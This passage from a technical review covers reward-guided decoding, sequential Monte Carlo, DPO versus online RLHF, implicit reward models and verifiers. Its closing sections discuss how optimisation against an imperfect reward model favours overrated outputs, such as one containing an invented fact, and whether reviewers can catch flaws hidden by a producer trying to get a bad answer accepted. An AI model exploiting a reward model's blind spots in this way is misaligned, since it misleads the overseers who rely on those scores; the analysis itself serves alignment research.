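*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies an ordinary reward model to prefixes despite the problem above. At each step, the method takes the ten most likely next tokens, adds a weighted reward-model score to the language model's score for each, and keeps the token with the highest total. In tests on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. GPT-4 rated the guided answers as better than or equal to the greedy ones for 64.33% of prompts.

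The reward figure is weak evidence because the same reward model guided the search and measured the result. The GPT-4 figure counts ties as successes. Still, the results suggest that real reward models carry some information about prefixes, even though their training doesn't guarantee it. Too much weight on the reward lowered even the average reward. Khanov and colleagues suspect that heavy weighting favours short-term gains, as one would expect if prefix scores are poor estimates of the final score.

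Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on prefixes, treating the first i tokens of the output that raters preferred as better than the first i tokens of the other. They tested this with ten candidate tokens per step and scored the outputs with a separate reward model. When GPT-2 Large summarised Reddit posts, their method averaged 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS, 2.2 for best-of-10 and 2.41 for PPO. In dialogue with Llama 2 7B, it averaged −0.88, narrowly ahead of ARGS but far behind best-of-10, which averaged 0.17. However, best-of-10 used much more computation in the dialogue test. It added nine times the computation of ordinary generation, while their method added about half, because the reward model was about a twentieth of the language model's size.

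These prefix scores estimate how likely an output with this beginning is to win a comparison in the preference data, which is different from a soft value. Rashid and colleagues prove that the resulting token probabilities don't match those of any single RLHF policy. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores each prefix by its best possible completion. It trains the reward model so that a prefix's score matches the highest score among its one-token extensions. This score is the soft value as β approaches zero, so it ignores how unlikely the best completion is. In the example, u would score 1 and v would score 3, and v's score would come entirely from D, the output with the invented fact.

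A search that keeps only one draft is also vulnerable to small errors that build up. The Bellman error is the mismatch between a prefix's estimated value and the value implied by the estimates for its extensions. If these mismatches inflate a path's probability by 1% per token, the path is about 145 times too likely after 500 tokens. According to *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026), the guarantee for single-draft steering is useful only if the Bellman error is below 1/(2T), where T is the number of steps, which is 0.001 for 500 steps.

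### Keeping many drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo works on a population of drafts at once, so it doesn't depend on any single one. The program extends every draft by a token or a block of tokens and weights each one according to how much its estimated value has risen. It then resamples the population, so promising drafts get copied and weak ones tend to disappear. It repeats these steps until the drafts are complete.

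With 100 drafts in the four-output example, about 80 begin with u and 20 with v. Weighting them by exp(V) and resampling leaves about 38 that begin with u and 62 that begin with v, so most of the remaining computation goes to the better branch. Soft best-of-n skips the resampling and weights only the finished outputs, so it would have to finish all of the roughly 80 drafts that begin with u.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network, called a twist function, to estimate exp(V/β) for each prefix. Poor estimates do less lasting damage here than when steering a single draft, because the final weights use the actual score. With enough drafts, the results approach the tilted distribution even if the twist function is wrong, but the number needed can be very large. Zhao and colleagues used the method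 to find rare undesirable outputs, write reviews with a chosen sentiment and fill in missing text. They also derived upper and lower bounds on log Z for estimating the KL divergence between a policy and its target in both directions. Researchers can use these estimates to check whether PPO has dropped some of the outputs it was supposed to keep.

*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value without a trained network, by sampling several continuations of a prefix and averaging their weights. This takes a lot of computation, so the method uses it only for repairs. The main pass weights drafts by the reward earned so far. When resampling produces duplicates of a low-reward draft, the program proposes a rewrite of the last few blocks and uses the value estimate to decide whether to accept it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method solved 87.8% of the programming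 problems in HumanEval and 78.4% of the mathematics problems in MATH500. It beat GRPO training on both without changing the model's parameters.

Their main pass depends on informative rewards for partial text. If the score arrives only at the end, as in standard RLHF, every draft has earned the same reward until the last token, so early resampling cannot favour better drafts.

### Training as stored search

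All these methods estimate values again for each prompt, but training can store the same information in the policy's weights. If training reached the tilted distribution exactly, ordinary sampling from the policy would give the same distribution of outputs as a perfect value-guided sampler, without look-ahead.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for stored values in a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. They took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and "entry level position" to "management position". They then compared each token's log-probability under the trained policy and the reference model. The tokens for the two errors stood out, although the training data had only compared whole summaries. This is one hand-picked example, but it shows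 how feedback on a finished output can be assigned to particular tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is optimal for *some* token-level reward. This is true even of badly trained models, so the proof doesn't establish that the stored values are good. The useful test is whether searching with those values improves the output.

They prove that the output with the highest r + β log π0 is also the most probable output under π*. In the example at β = 1, that output is C, with a total of 0.10, just ahead of D with 0.00. Beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step, can therefore act as a reward-guided search without calling a reward model. But because it looks for a single best output, it loses the variety of the tilted distribution.

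On Reddit summaries, beam search with five beams raised the win rates of DPO-trained models by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a sign of overoptimisation. The stored values were accurate enough to guide a search with five beams, but a wider search selected summaries that those values overrated.

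#### Values from a smaller model

A small model's stored values can also guide a larger model. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference in log-probability between a small tuned model and its untuned version as the value of a prefix. The large model writes several continuations of each partial output, a chunk at a time, and the program keeps those with the highest values. If each chunk is a whole output and the program keeps just one, the method is best-of-n. The search needs only the text from the large model, so it works when the two models use different tokens or the large one is available only through an API.

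On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama 3 70B Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The small models guiding them won only about 10% of their own comparisons, so a model can help judge partial answers even if it can't write equally good ones. *W2S-AlignTree* uses a similar signal with Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead before choosing each continuation.

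#### What training leaves unused

Developers usually discard PPO's value network after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and used it to guide Monte Carlo tree search. The network estimates future reward minus future KL penalties under the current policy. If that policy is optimal and there is no discounting, this quantity equals the soft value. In the example, the average score after v is 2.48 and the remaining penalty is 0.12, so the value is 2.36.

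To choose each token, the program runs simulations, 50 in the main experiments. Each simulation follows tokens that have high estimated values, or that have high probability under the policy but have rarely been tried in the search. When a simulation reaches a new prefix, the value network scores that prefix, and the program updates the estimates for every prefix along the path. After the simulations, the program picks a token according to how often they passed through it.

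One task was to continue a negative text in a positive tone. These were the success rates:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4% |
| Best-of-50, chosen by the value network | 51.5% |
| Value network, looking one token ahead | 62.5% |
| PPO training with four times as many steps | 75.5% |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0% |
| Tree search with the value network | 86.7% |

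Longer training closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original policy and the best search, which fits the idea that training gradually stores what a search would find. The reward model did worse in the same search, which supports using a value network to score prefixes. The best-of-50 result is harder to interpret because it used the value network to select the winners, and a reward model might have selected better ones.

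The gains were much smaller for a helpful and harmless chatbot, the task closest to ordinary RLHF. Tree search raised the average reward from 1.718 to 1.753 and beat the plain policy by 5 percentage points in human evaluation. Guiding the search with the reward model gave an average reward of 1.700, lower than with no search.

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, designed a reward function for both training and search. (A PRM, or process reward model, scores individual steps of reasoning.) They trained a network alongside the policy to distinguish steps in correct solutions from steps in the policy's current outputs. The reward for a step is a learned score minus the step's log-probability under the policy. If the network were perfect and the correct solutions came from the current policy, then by Bayes' theorem this reward would equal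 the change in the log-probability of finishing correctly. A search needs this quantity, and training the network requires no labels for individual steps.

Training with this reward and a checkable reward for the final answer raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 48.9 to 57.5. Jin and colleagues then used the network to choose among 64 solutions from the trained policy, which raised the average on three mathematics benchmarks from 55.3 to 61.3. Across four language models, the network outperformed a process reward model trained on labelled steps by 2.4%. Some of the improvement may come from voting, since the method adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer. But the scores themselves also helped, because the method beat plain majority voting with the same number of samples.

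These results show that a policy can fail to use everything in the reward it was trained on. They don't show that search could replace training, because both Liu's and Jin's experiments began with trained policies. Evidence that it could comes from searches on untrained models. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues make their own comparison with GRPO and also cite work by Karan and Du, in which sampling from a sharpened version of the original distribution, without a reward, performed about as well as reinforcement learning.

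Unlike training, search has to be repeated for every prompt. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that tree search with 50 simulations per token is 100 times slower than ordinary generation, although reusing parts of the tree reduces the slowdown. Search makes more sense for a few difficult prompts or a reward that changes often, while training makes more sense for a model that will answer millions of similar requests.

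### When the tree is unpredictable

Appending a token to a text always gives the same longer text, so the policy's choices are the only source of chance in the tree. This isn't true for an agent that uses tools or talks to people, because a search engine may return different results for the same query at different times, and a user may answer a question in many ways.

This changes how to calculate values. The agent can't choose how a tool behaves, so the correct calculation takes an ordinary average over the tool's results and tilts only the agent's own choices. Suppose that, before tilting, an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions. One always scores 1, and the other calls an unreliable tool that leads to a score of 4 or −4 with equal probability. Calling the tool scores 0 on average, so at β = 1 the tilted agent calls it 27% of the time. Tilting by soft values would raise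 this to 91%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the good result, and the tool call's soft value is therefore 3.31. That weighting is correct in a text tree, where the policy can learn to choose the good continuation.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) applied sequential Monte Carlo to agents in *Agentic Monte Carlo*. Their formal target treats the environment's responses as part of the policy, so it has this bias towards gambling when the environment is unpredictable. In practice, they train the value model to predict average future reward, which is simpler and reduces the bias. Their method runs 15 copies of an agent in parallel, uses the value model at selected steps to decide which runs to duplicate and which to drop, and keeps the run with the highest reward at the end. They tested it in a simulated shop (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and a crafting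 game (TextCraft), with the OpenAI models' built-in reasoning turned off.

| Environment | Agent's language model | One run | Best-of-15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TextCraft | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

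Most of the improvement over a single run came from making 15 attempts. The value model usually added less, and in TextCraft with GPT-5.1 it made the results worse. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's runs were too short and too uniformly good for the value model to learn which ones to keep, so the search dropped some that would have succeeded. Best-of-15 avoids this because it lets every run finish.

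With 25 copies per task, the method overtook GRPO training of the same 3-billion-parameter model on SciWorld. The search can also guide models whose weights are private, which GRPO can't train. With GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 0.67 on SciWorld for $0.06, while best-of-15 with GPT-5.1 scored 0.53 for $0.18. These costs are for running the agent and exclude the trial runs needed beforehand to train the search's value model.

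All of this requires running the same task many times and checking the reward before choosing a result. A simulated shop allows that, but an agent can't send 15 versions of an email to a customer and keep the one that gets the best reply. Unless it can simulate the customer, it has to rely on the policy it learned in training.

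## The reward model as a verifier that narrows the search

Developers can train a policy on a set of human comparisons in two ways. In offline training, they fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without generating new outputs. In online training, they usually fit a reward model to the comparisons first, then train the policy using that model's scores for new outputs the policy generates. Online training takes more work and usually gives better results, which is surprising because both methods start from the same human choices.

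*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the puzzle in terms of information. A reward model learns about preferences only from the comparisons and the language model it is built on, and offline training has both. Processing data can lose information but can't create it, a result called the data processing inequality. The reward model's scores for new outputs therefore add no new human judgements, and training through a reward model should, at best, lose no information.

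One proposed explanation is that judging outputs is simpler than writing them. A simple reward model takes fewer comparisons to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

### Fitting a policy without a reward model

The best-known offline method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023. It starts from the formula for the tilted distribution, rearranged to give the reward:

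r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. Replacing the reward model with the policy in the reward model's training loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y1)/π0(y1)) − β log(π(y2)/π0(y2))),

where y1 is the output the rater preferred. The quantity β log(π/π0) is called the policy's implicit reward.

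In the four-output example, all the implicit rewards are 0 before training, so the policy predicts a 50% chance that raters prefer either output in any pair. For the tilted distribution at β = 1, C has an implicit reward of log(0.323/0.15) = 0.77 and D has log(0.293/0.05) = 1.77. The difference is 1, which is also the difference between their reward-model scores, so the policy and the reward model both predict that raters choose D over C 73% of the time.

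The loss constrains only the outputs that appear in the comparisons. Suppose raters compare only B and C and choose C 73% of the time. Any policy that makes C 1.36 times as likely as B then minimises the loss. The tilted distribution, with B at 24% and C at 32%, minimises it, but so does a policy with B at 0.42%, C at 0.58% and D at 99%.

Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO, but on pairs generated during training. The policy generates several outputs for a prompt, and a judge, often a reward model, ranks them. Researchers can therefore compare offline and online training without changing the loss.

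### When the two routes agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the two routes lead to the same policy. The main condition is that reward models can represent the same set of scoring functions that policies can express as log-probabilities. This is a reasonable idealisation, since developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same network.

The proof is short if we set β to 1 and replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The first stage of RLHF finds the scoring function r that best predicts the comparisons. Offline training searches the same set of functions by the same criterion, so it finds the same function. The second stage of RLHF then finds the policy closest, in reverse KL, to the distribution proportional to exp(r). Because r is already the log-probability of some policy, that policy matches the distribution exactly, and the second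 stage returns it.

With a reference model, the same argument shows that RLHF and DPO agree if the policy class contains the best-fitting policies both with and without the reference term. The four-output example meets these conditions because each output has its own logit. If raters' choices follow the reward-model scores and cover all four outputs, both methods produce the tilted distribution.

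The theorem assumes that training reaches an exact optimum. When the comparisons leave several policies tied for best, it shows only that both routes have the same set of optima, so two real training runs could still reach different optima.

### The summarisation experiments

To see whether the routes agree in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss throughout, and trained the reward model on the same comparisons and from the same starting model as the offline policy. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference gives these win rates, averaged over three runs:

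| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training doesn't explain the advantage of online DPO, because one pass of offline DPO takes as many gradient steps as online DPO from the starting model, and two passes take as many as online DPO after offline DPO. In the last row, a reward model trained on comparisons that the smaller policy had already learned from still raised that policy's win rate by 9.6 points.

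Reward variance can't explain the gap either, because the DPO loss uses only which output won, not the scores. But in online training the outputs came from the policy, and choosing the best and worst of 25 probably made the contrast within each pair larger than in the human comparisons. The table doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Other researchers have found similar advantages for fresh data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that collecting new pairs with the updated model at each iteration gave much stronger results than standard DPO. In one earlier comparison, semi-online DPO could do better than the fully online version when the reference model was updated more often. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also reports that iterative DPO consistently beat offline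 DPO.

The advantage may depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO-based RLHF on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data. At small KL divergences, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same divergence. As DPO training continued, the policy became better at predicting held-out human choices, but the quality of its own outputs peaked and then fell. The RLHF run showed no such decline over the range tested.

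He and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. DPO learns from real human judgements, but the policy may no longer produce the outputs that people judged. RLHF trains on outputs the policy does produce, using a reward model's estimates in place of human judgements.

### Rival explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues consider five alternatives to their own explanation. One is that feedback on the policy's own outputs is inherently more useful. They object that the reward model's labels contain no new human judgements. In principle, a program could also calculate the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling from the policy, so online samples aren't logically necessary, though they may still make a practical algorithm work better.

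Another explanation is that offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model. If D never appears in the data, for example, the offline loss doesn't penalise the policy that gives D 99% of the time. Online training measures divergence on the policy's own outputs, so the same policy would incur a penalty of 2.9β. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but cite work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap. They also point out that their offline and online runs use the same regulariser. That second argument is weak because the rival explanation is that the same regulariser works better on the policy's own outputs.

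The remaining explanations led to experiments:

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples make optimisation easier, even if they add no information | Nearly triple the prompts used for online DPO | Win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs from the starting model, labelled by GPT-4o | Online DPO still raised the offline policy's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% |
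| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar outputs | Use each kind of reward to choose the best of up to 25 samples | Separate reward models chose better outputs than implicit rewards did |

The last result supports the explanation it was meant to test, but separate reward models also did better on held-out comparisons like those in training. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average likelihood they gave to the human choice was 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. Part of that difference could reflect the scale of the scores, since small score differences keep every prediction near 0.5. But scale doesn't affect best-of-n results, which also favoured the separate reward model. Saying that separate reward models generalise better therefore doesn't explain why two nearly identical networks, trained on the same data, should differ.

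### Searching only for policies with a simple verifier

Swamy and colleagues favour an answer that starts from the generation-verification gap. A task has this gap when judging an output is easier than producing a good one. A Sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. If summarisation has such a gap, the rule that separates good summaries from bad ones is simpler than the procedure for writing good ones.

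They use a maze to show how this affects the data a learner needs. A learner can learn to judge routes just by seeing that people prefer those that reach the exit without crossing a wall. But a policy that learns directly which way to go needs enough data to determine the best direction at every junction.

Similarly, a reward model for language has to score only finished text, while a policy's token probabilities depend on the soft value of every prefix, which averages over all the ways the text could continue. Computing those values from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, but recovering them from a policy only requires taking logarithms. Swamy and colleagues argue that fitting the log-probabilities directly, as DPO does, is as hard as learning to generate.

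An extreme case shows how much a simple verifier can narrow the search. Suppose an output has ten tokens with two options each, which allows 1,024 outputs. If the reward follows one of 100 known rules, there are only 100 optimal policies, and seven well-chosen, error-free comparisons could be enough to identify the right one. If the reward can rank the outputs in any order, a learner needs at least 8,769 comparisons to determine the full ranking. A real policy network doesn't treat every output separately, so the difference in practice is much smaller.

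Swamy and colleagues prove a matching theorem for any set of simple reward models and the policies that are optimal for them. If reinforcement learning finds the optimum exactly, the two-stage procedure gives the same result as choosing the policy from that optimal set that best fits the comparisons. Offline training could in principle search the same narrow set, but they know of no practical way to restrict the search to it without first learning a reward model.

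The theorem doesn't explain why the reward model would be simple. When the classes match, there are as many possible reward models as policies, so neither route has an advantage in numbers alone. Swamy and colleagues rely instead on the observation that large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. Researchers disagree about why networks do this.

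Their evidence for a gap in summarisation is that larger policies wrote better summaries, but a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, used in best-of-n, chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's size. This evidence is indirect, because the size of network that suffices for a task is only a rough measure of the task's complexity.

#### Two tasks where the advantage should disappear

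If the hypothesis is right, online training should have little advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this situation in two ways.

The first experiment simplified the writing by asking for two-word summaries. With so few tokens, a policy needs almost no planning, and its probabilities follow almost directly from the scores. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%. A further round of online DPO raised it to 23.2%, a gain of only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 9.6 on ordinary summaries.

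They then made judging harder by using ROUGE-L as the reward, which counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. Neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the reference, so perfect judging would require predicting the reference for every post, and a model that could do that could also output it as its summary. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and online DPO scored 0.352. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so there was some room to improve.

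Both results match the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. A modest number of comparisons can cover most of the plausible two-word summaries of a post, so the gap should also be small if it comes from poor coverage. With ROUGE-L, the learned reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, because it had to predict the wording of a text that wasn't in its input.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should close with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy without a verifier. In the 2025 version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on progressively smaller fractions of their dataset and found a fairly constant gap of 10 to 12 points. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. This may be true, but the prediction remains untested. They also expect a larger online advantage on tasks that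 need longer planning, such as work by software agents.

Some gains from online training appear without a separate verifier. Ultra-DPO, a method from He and colleagues, adds fresh outputs to ordinary DPO and scores them with the policy's own implicit reward. It beat both DPO and several forms of RLHF on their benchmarks. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that using a DPO policy's implicit reward to select among the policy's own samples could improve its win rate, though a separate reward model selected better ones. These gains can't come from a simpler verifier, so a simpler verifier is probably only part of the reason online training helps.

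### Learning from scores or from good examples

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) argues for verifiers without assuming that judging is easier to learn than writing. It compares two uses of a data budget of n solutions. A verifier-free method imitates n correct solutions from an expert, while a verifier-based method collects n solutions from the starting model, correct or not, with a reward for each.

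The reward favours short solutions. A model has a budget of H tokens, and once it reaches the correct answer it receives a reward of 1 for every token left. Reaching the answer after 200 tokens of a 1,000-token budget therefore gives a reward of about 800.

Setlur and colleagues prove that verifier-based training has the advantage if the starting model meets two conditions. Its solutions must be heterogeneous, meaning that expected reward varies a lot with the tokens it chooses. Its rewards must also be anti-concentrated, meaning that it has a reasonable chance of producing a solution clearly better than its average.

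Under these conditions, every verifier-free method can fall short of the best nearby expert by about H/√n in the worst case, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. When H and n are both 10,000, these bounds are 100 and 1. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the token budget, the gap between the two kinds of method grows like √H.

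The difference comes from what the data contain. An expert may solve a problem directly on some attempts and take a long, indirect route on others, and all of these solutions can be correct. A learner that only imitates has to copy the whole mixture, because the examples aren't labelled by quality. Rewards identify the direct solutions as better, and anti-concentration ensures that the starting model produces enough of them to learn from.

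Setlur and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared verifier-free models, which learned to imitate texts where several failed attempts led up to a correct one, with best-of-n using a trained verifier. Best-of-n matched the verifier-free models' accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens at run time, or with about a sixth of the training data. The verifier-free models were 2.1 percentage points better on the problems with the least varied solutions, while best-of-n was 4.7 points better on those with the most varied.

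Swamy and colleagues cite this work in support of their hypothesis, but it doesn't explain the gap between offline and online DPO. Offline DPO also learns which outputs are worse, so it isn't verifier-free in this sense. The result shows that judgements of quality are useful, but it doesn't show whether a developer should train a reward model on them first.

### Verifying without being able to generate

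Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. They compare ordinary, explicit reward models with the implicit rewards of policies trained as in DPO. The implicit rewards often rank outputs less accurately. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can learn to recognise good outputs without learning to write them, so the generation-verification gap is a weaker explanation for the difference than it seems.

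An implicit reward depends on how much a policy has changed an output's probability, so an output can have a high reward and still be very unlikely. Suppose the reference model solves a problem one time in a billion. At β = 1, a policy can give every correct solution an implicit reward 3 points above every incorrect one by making correct solutions about 20 times as likely relative to the rest. It then ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one, but solves the problem only about 20 times in a billion.

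They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is widely believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes, only one of which was a valid cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route with an accuracy of 0.993, slightly better than the explicit reward model's 0.980. The same policy generated no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

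Razin and colleagues argue that implicit rewards do worse because they depend more on the exact wording of an output. An explicit reward model scores an internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit reward adds up changes in the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at a given position sum to one, so making "yes" more likely as the first word can make "certainly" less likely, even though both express agreement.

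In a small experiment, explicit and implicit reward models were trained to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both were perfect on those phrasings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit ones had an accuracy of about 0.02, far worse than guessing.

With more natural data the differences were smaller, and they sometimes went the other way. These are average accuracies for six language models trained on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences:

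| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

#### The parts of the explanation that survive

Swamy and colleagues use the generation-verification gap to explain why DPO's implicit reward judges outputs less accurately than a separate reward model, and why DPO's policy produces worse outputs than an online policy. Razin and colleagues challenge the first explanation by showing that a policy can judge outputs almost perfectly without being able to generate good ones. Having to learn to generate therefore can't be the general reason that implicit rewards judge badly. Their sensitivity to wording fits the evidence better.

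The second explanation may still be right. Razin and colleagues say that such gaps may explain why policies trained with DPO and RLHF perform differently. Searching only among policies that are optimal for a simple verifier could still lead to better outputs from limited data. But their work also suggests a competing cause, which is that a policy may produce worse outputs just because it has learned superficial features of the wording.

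The Hamiltonian experiment doesn't show that online training would have produced a better generator. The policy in the one-in-a-billion example is exactly the tilted distribution for a reward of 3 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so perfect RLHF at the same β would produce the same policy. The size of the reward relative to β and the reference model's coverage limit how well the policy can generate correct solutions, whichever training method the developer uses. In practice, online training would also almost never sample a correct solution to reward.

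The experiment shows that accuracy on comparisons is a poor measure of a policy. He and colleagues saw a milder version of this when their DPO policy kept getting better at predicting human choices while its outputs got worse.

### What a reward model verifies

In the broad sense, a verifier is anything that judges a finished output. Razin and colleagues use a stricter definition for tasks where every output is either correct or incorrect. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if, for every prompt, every correct output y⁺ and every incorrect output y⁻,

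r(x, y⁺) ≥ r(x, y⁻) + δ,

where δ is greater than zero. A verifier in this sense never ranks an incorrect output above a correct one, however unusual either may be.

The reward model in the four-output example fails this test if only C counts as correct, because it scores C at 2, above A and B but below D at 3. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this failure, because it averages over the pairs a tester happens to draw, while the definition covers all possible pairs. If the tester pairs C with incorrect outputs drawn from the reference model, D appears in only 6% of the pairs, so the reward model gets 94% right.

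A learned reward model predicts raters' choices, which is different from judging correctness. If raters can't detect the invented fact in D and choose it over C 73% of the time, a reward model that predicts this is accurate, and more comparisons from the same raters won't correct the higher score it gives D. The model verifies approval, which is evidence of quality only to the extent that raters can recognise quality. Swamy and colleagues also note that disagreement among raters can produce preferences that no single score can represent.

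Programs that check outputs also have limits, though narrower ones than a reward model's. A proof checker establishes that a proof follows the rules, but not that the theorem is the one the user wanted. A person can still say exactly what a pass means, which nobody can do for a reward-model score of 3.

### When verification is harder

The idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one often comes from problems such as Sudoku or guessing a password. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that these examples are selected. They belong to NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that are easy to check, so they are weaker evidence that checking is easier in general.

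The post gives a counterexample from the theory of computation. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. A reply to the post gives a more practical example. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Defenders of the usual view reply that a person who delegates work doesn't have to accept arbitrary answers. They can ask for a program that obviously halts, or for one with a proof that it halts, and send back anything they can't follow. Someone who multiplies two primes can hand over the primes with the product. People also review papers more easily than they write them, and can tell that software is useful without being able to build it.

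This reply is convincing when the producer is cooperative or careless, but less so when the producer is trying to get a bad answer accepted. The post's defenders argue that reviewing looks easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every flaw. To approve software as secure, a reviewer has to rule out every attack, while an attacker needs to hide only one. Sending back suspicious work doesn't help if the dangerous answer looks fine.

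Critics of the post answer that flaws are hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, so other AI systems could search for flaws and report them to people. One of these critics had looked at entries to a contest for deceptively written C programs and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. The other side replies that people would mostly fail to notice when this doesn't work. Another participant points out that confirming and correcting a series of flaws never establishes that none remain.

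The two sides are largely talking about different tasks. Checking a specific claim that comes with evidence is often much easier than producing it, but checking that an output has no flaws can be harder than writing a good one. RLHF is closer to the second task, because the reward model gives a single score to the whole output, usually without a proof to check.

The adversarial case matters even if the policy has no intention to deceive, because training makes overrated outputs more common. The reward model increasingly has to score the outputs it is most likely to get wrong. The summarisation experiments show that a learned reward model can be good enough to improve a small model's summaries over a round or two of training, but they don't test whether it stays reliable under much stronger optimisation.

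Narrowing the search helps when a simple rule captures what the designers want, but simplicity can also work against them. If the simplest rule that fits the comparisons is that confident, polished answers are better, then D is the best output under that rule, and the search will exclude the policies that reliably give C.

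## Searching against an imperfect reward model

A search for high scores also finds the outputs whose scores are too high. In the four-output example, the only such output is D, which scores 3 but has a true reward of −1. The harder best-of-n or tilting optimises the score, the more often D appears:

| Method | Mean score | Mean true reward | Probability of D | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (n = 1) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
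| Best-of-4 | 1.71 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Best-of-16 | 2.53 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 1.70 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.96 | −0.89 | 0.96 | 2.79 |
| Tilting, β = 2 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Tilting, β = 1 | 1.76 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Tilting, β = 0.5 | 2.55 | −0.05 | 0.65 | 1.65 |

Under best-of-n, the mean true reward peaks at n = 4, and from n = 13 onwards it is lower than with no search. Under tilting, it is at most 0.67 for any value of β. The mean score rises throughout in both cases, and developers can usually see only the score.

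Best-of-16 and tilting at β = 0.5 have almost the same mean score and KL divergence from the reference model, but their true rewards differ by 0.34 because tilting reaches that score with more of D and less of C. The mean score and KL divergence are therefore not enough to determine how much harm the optimisation has done.

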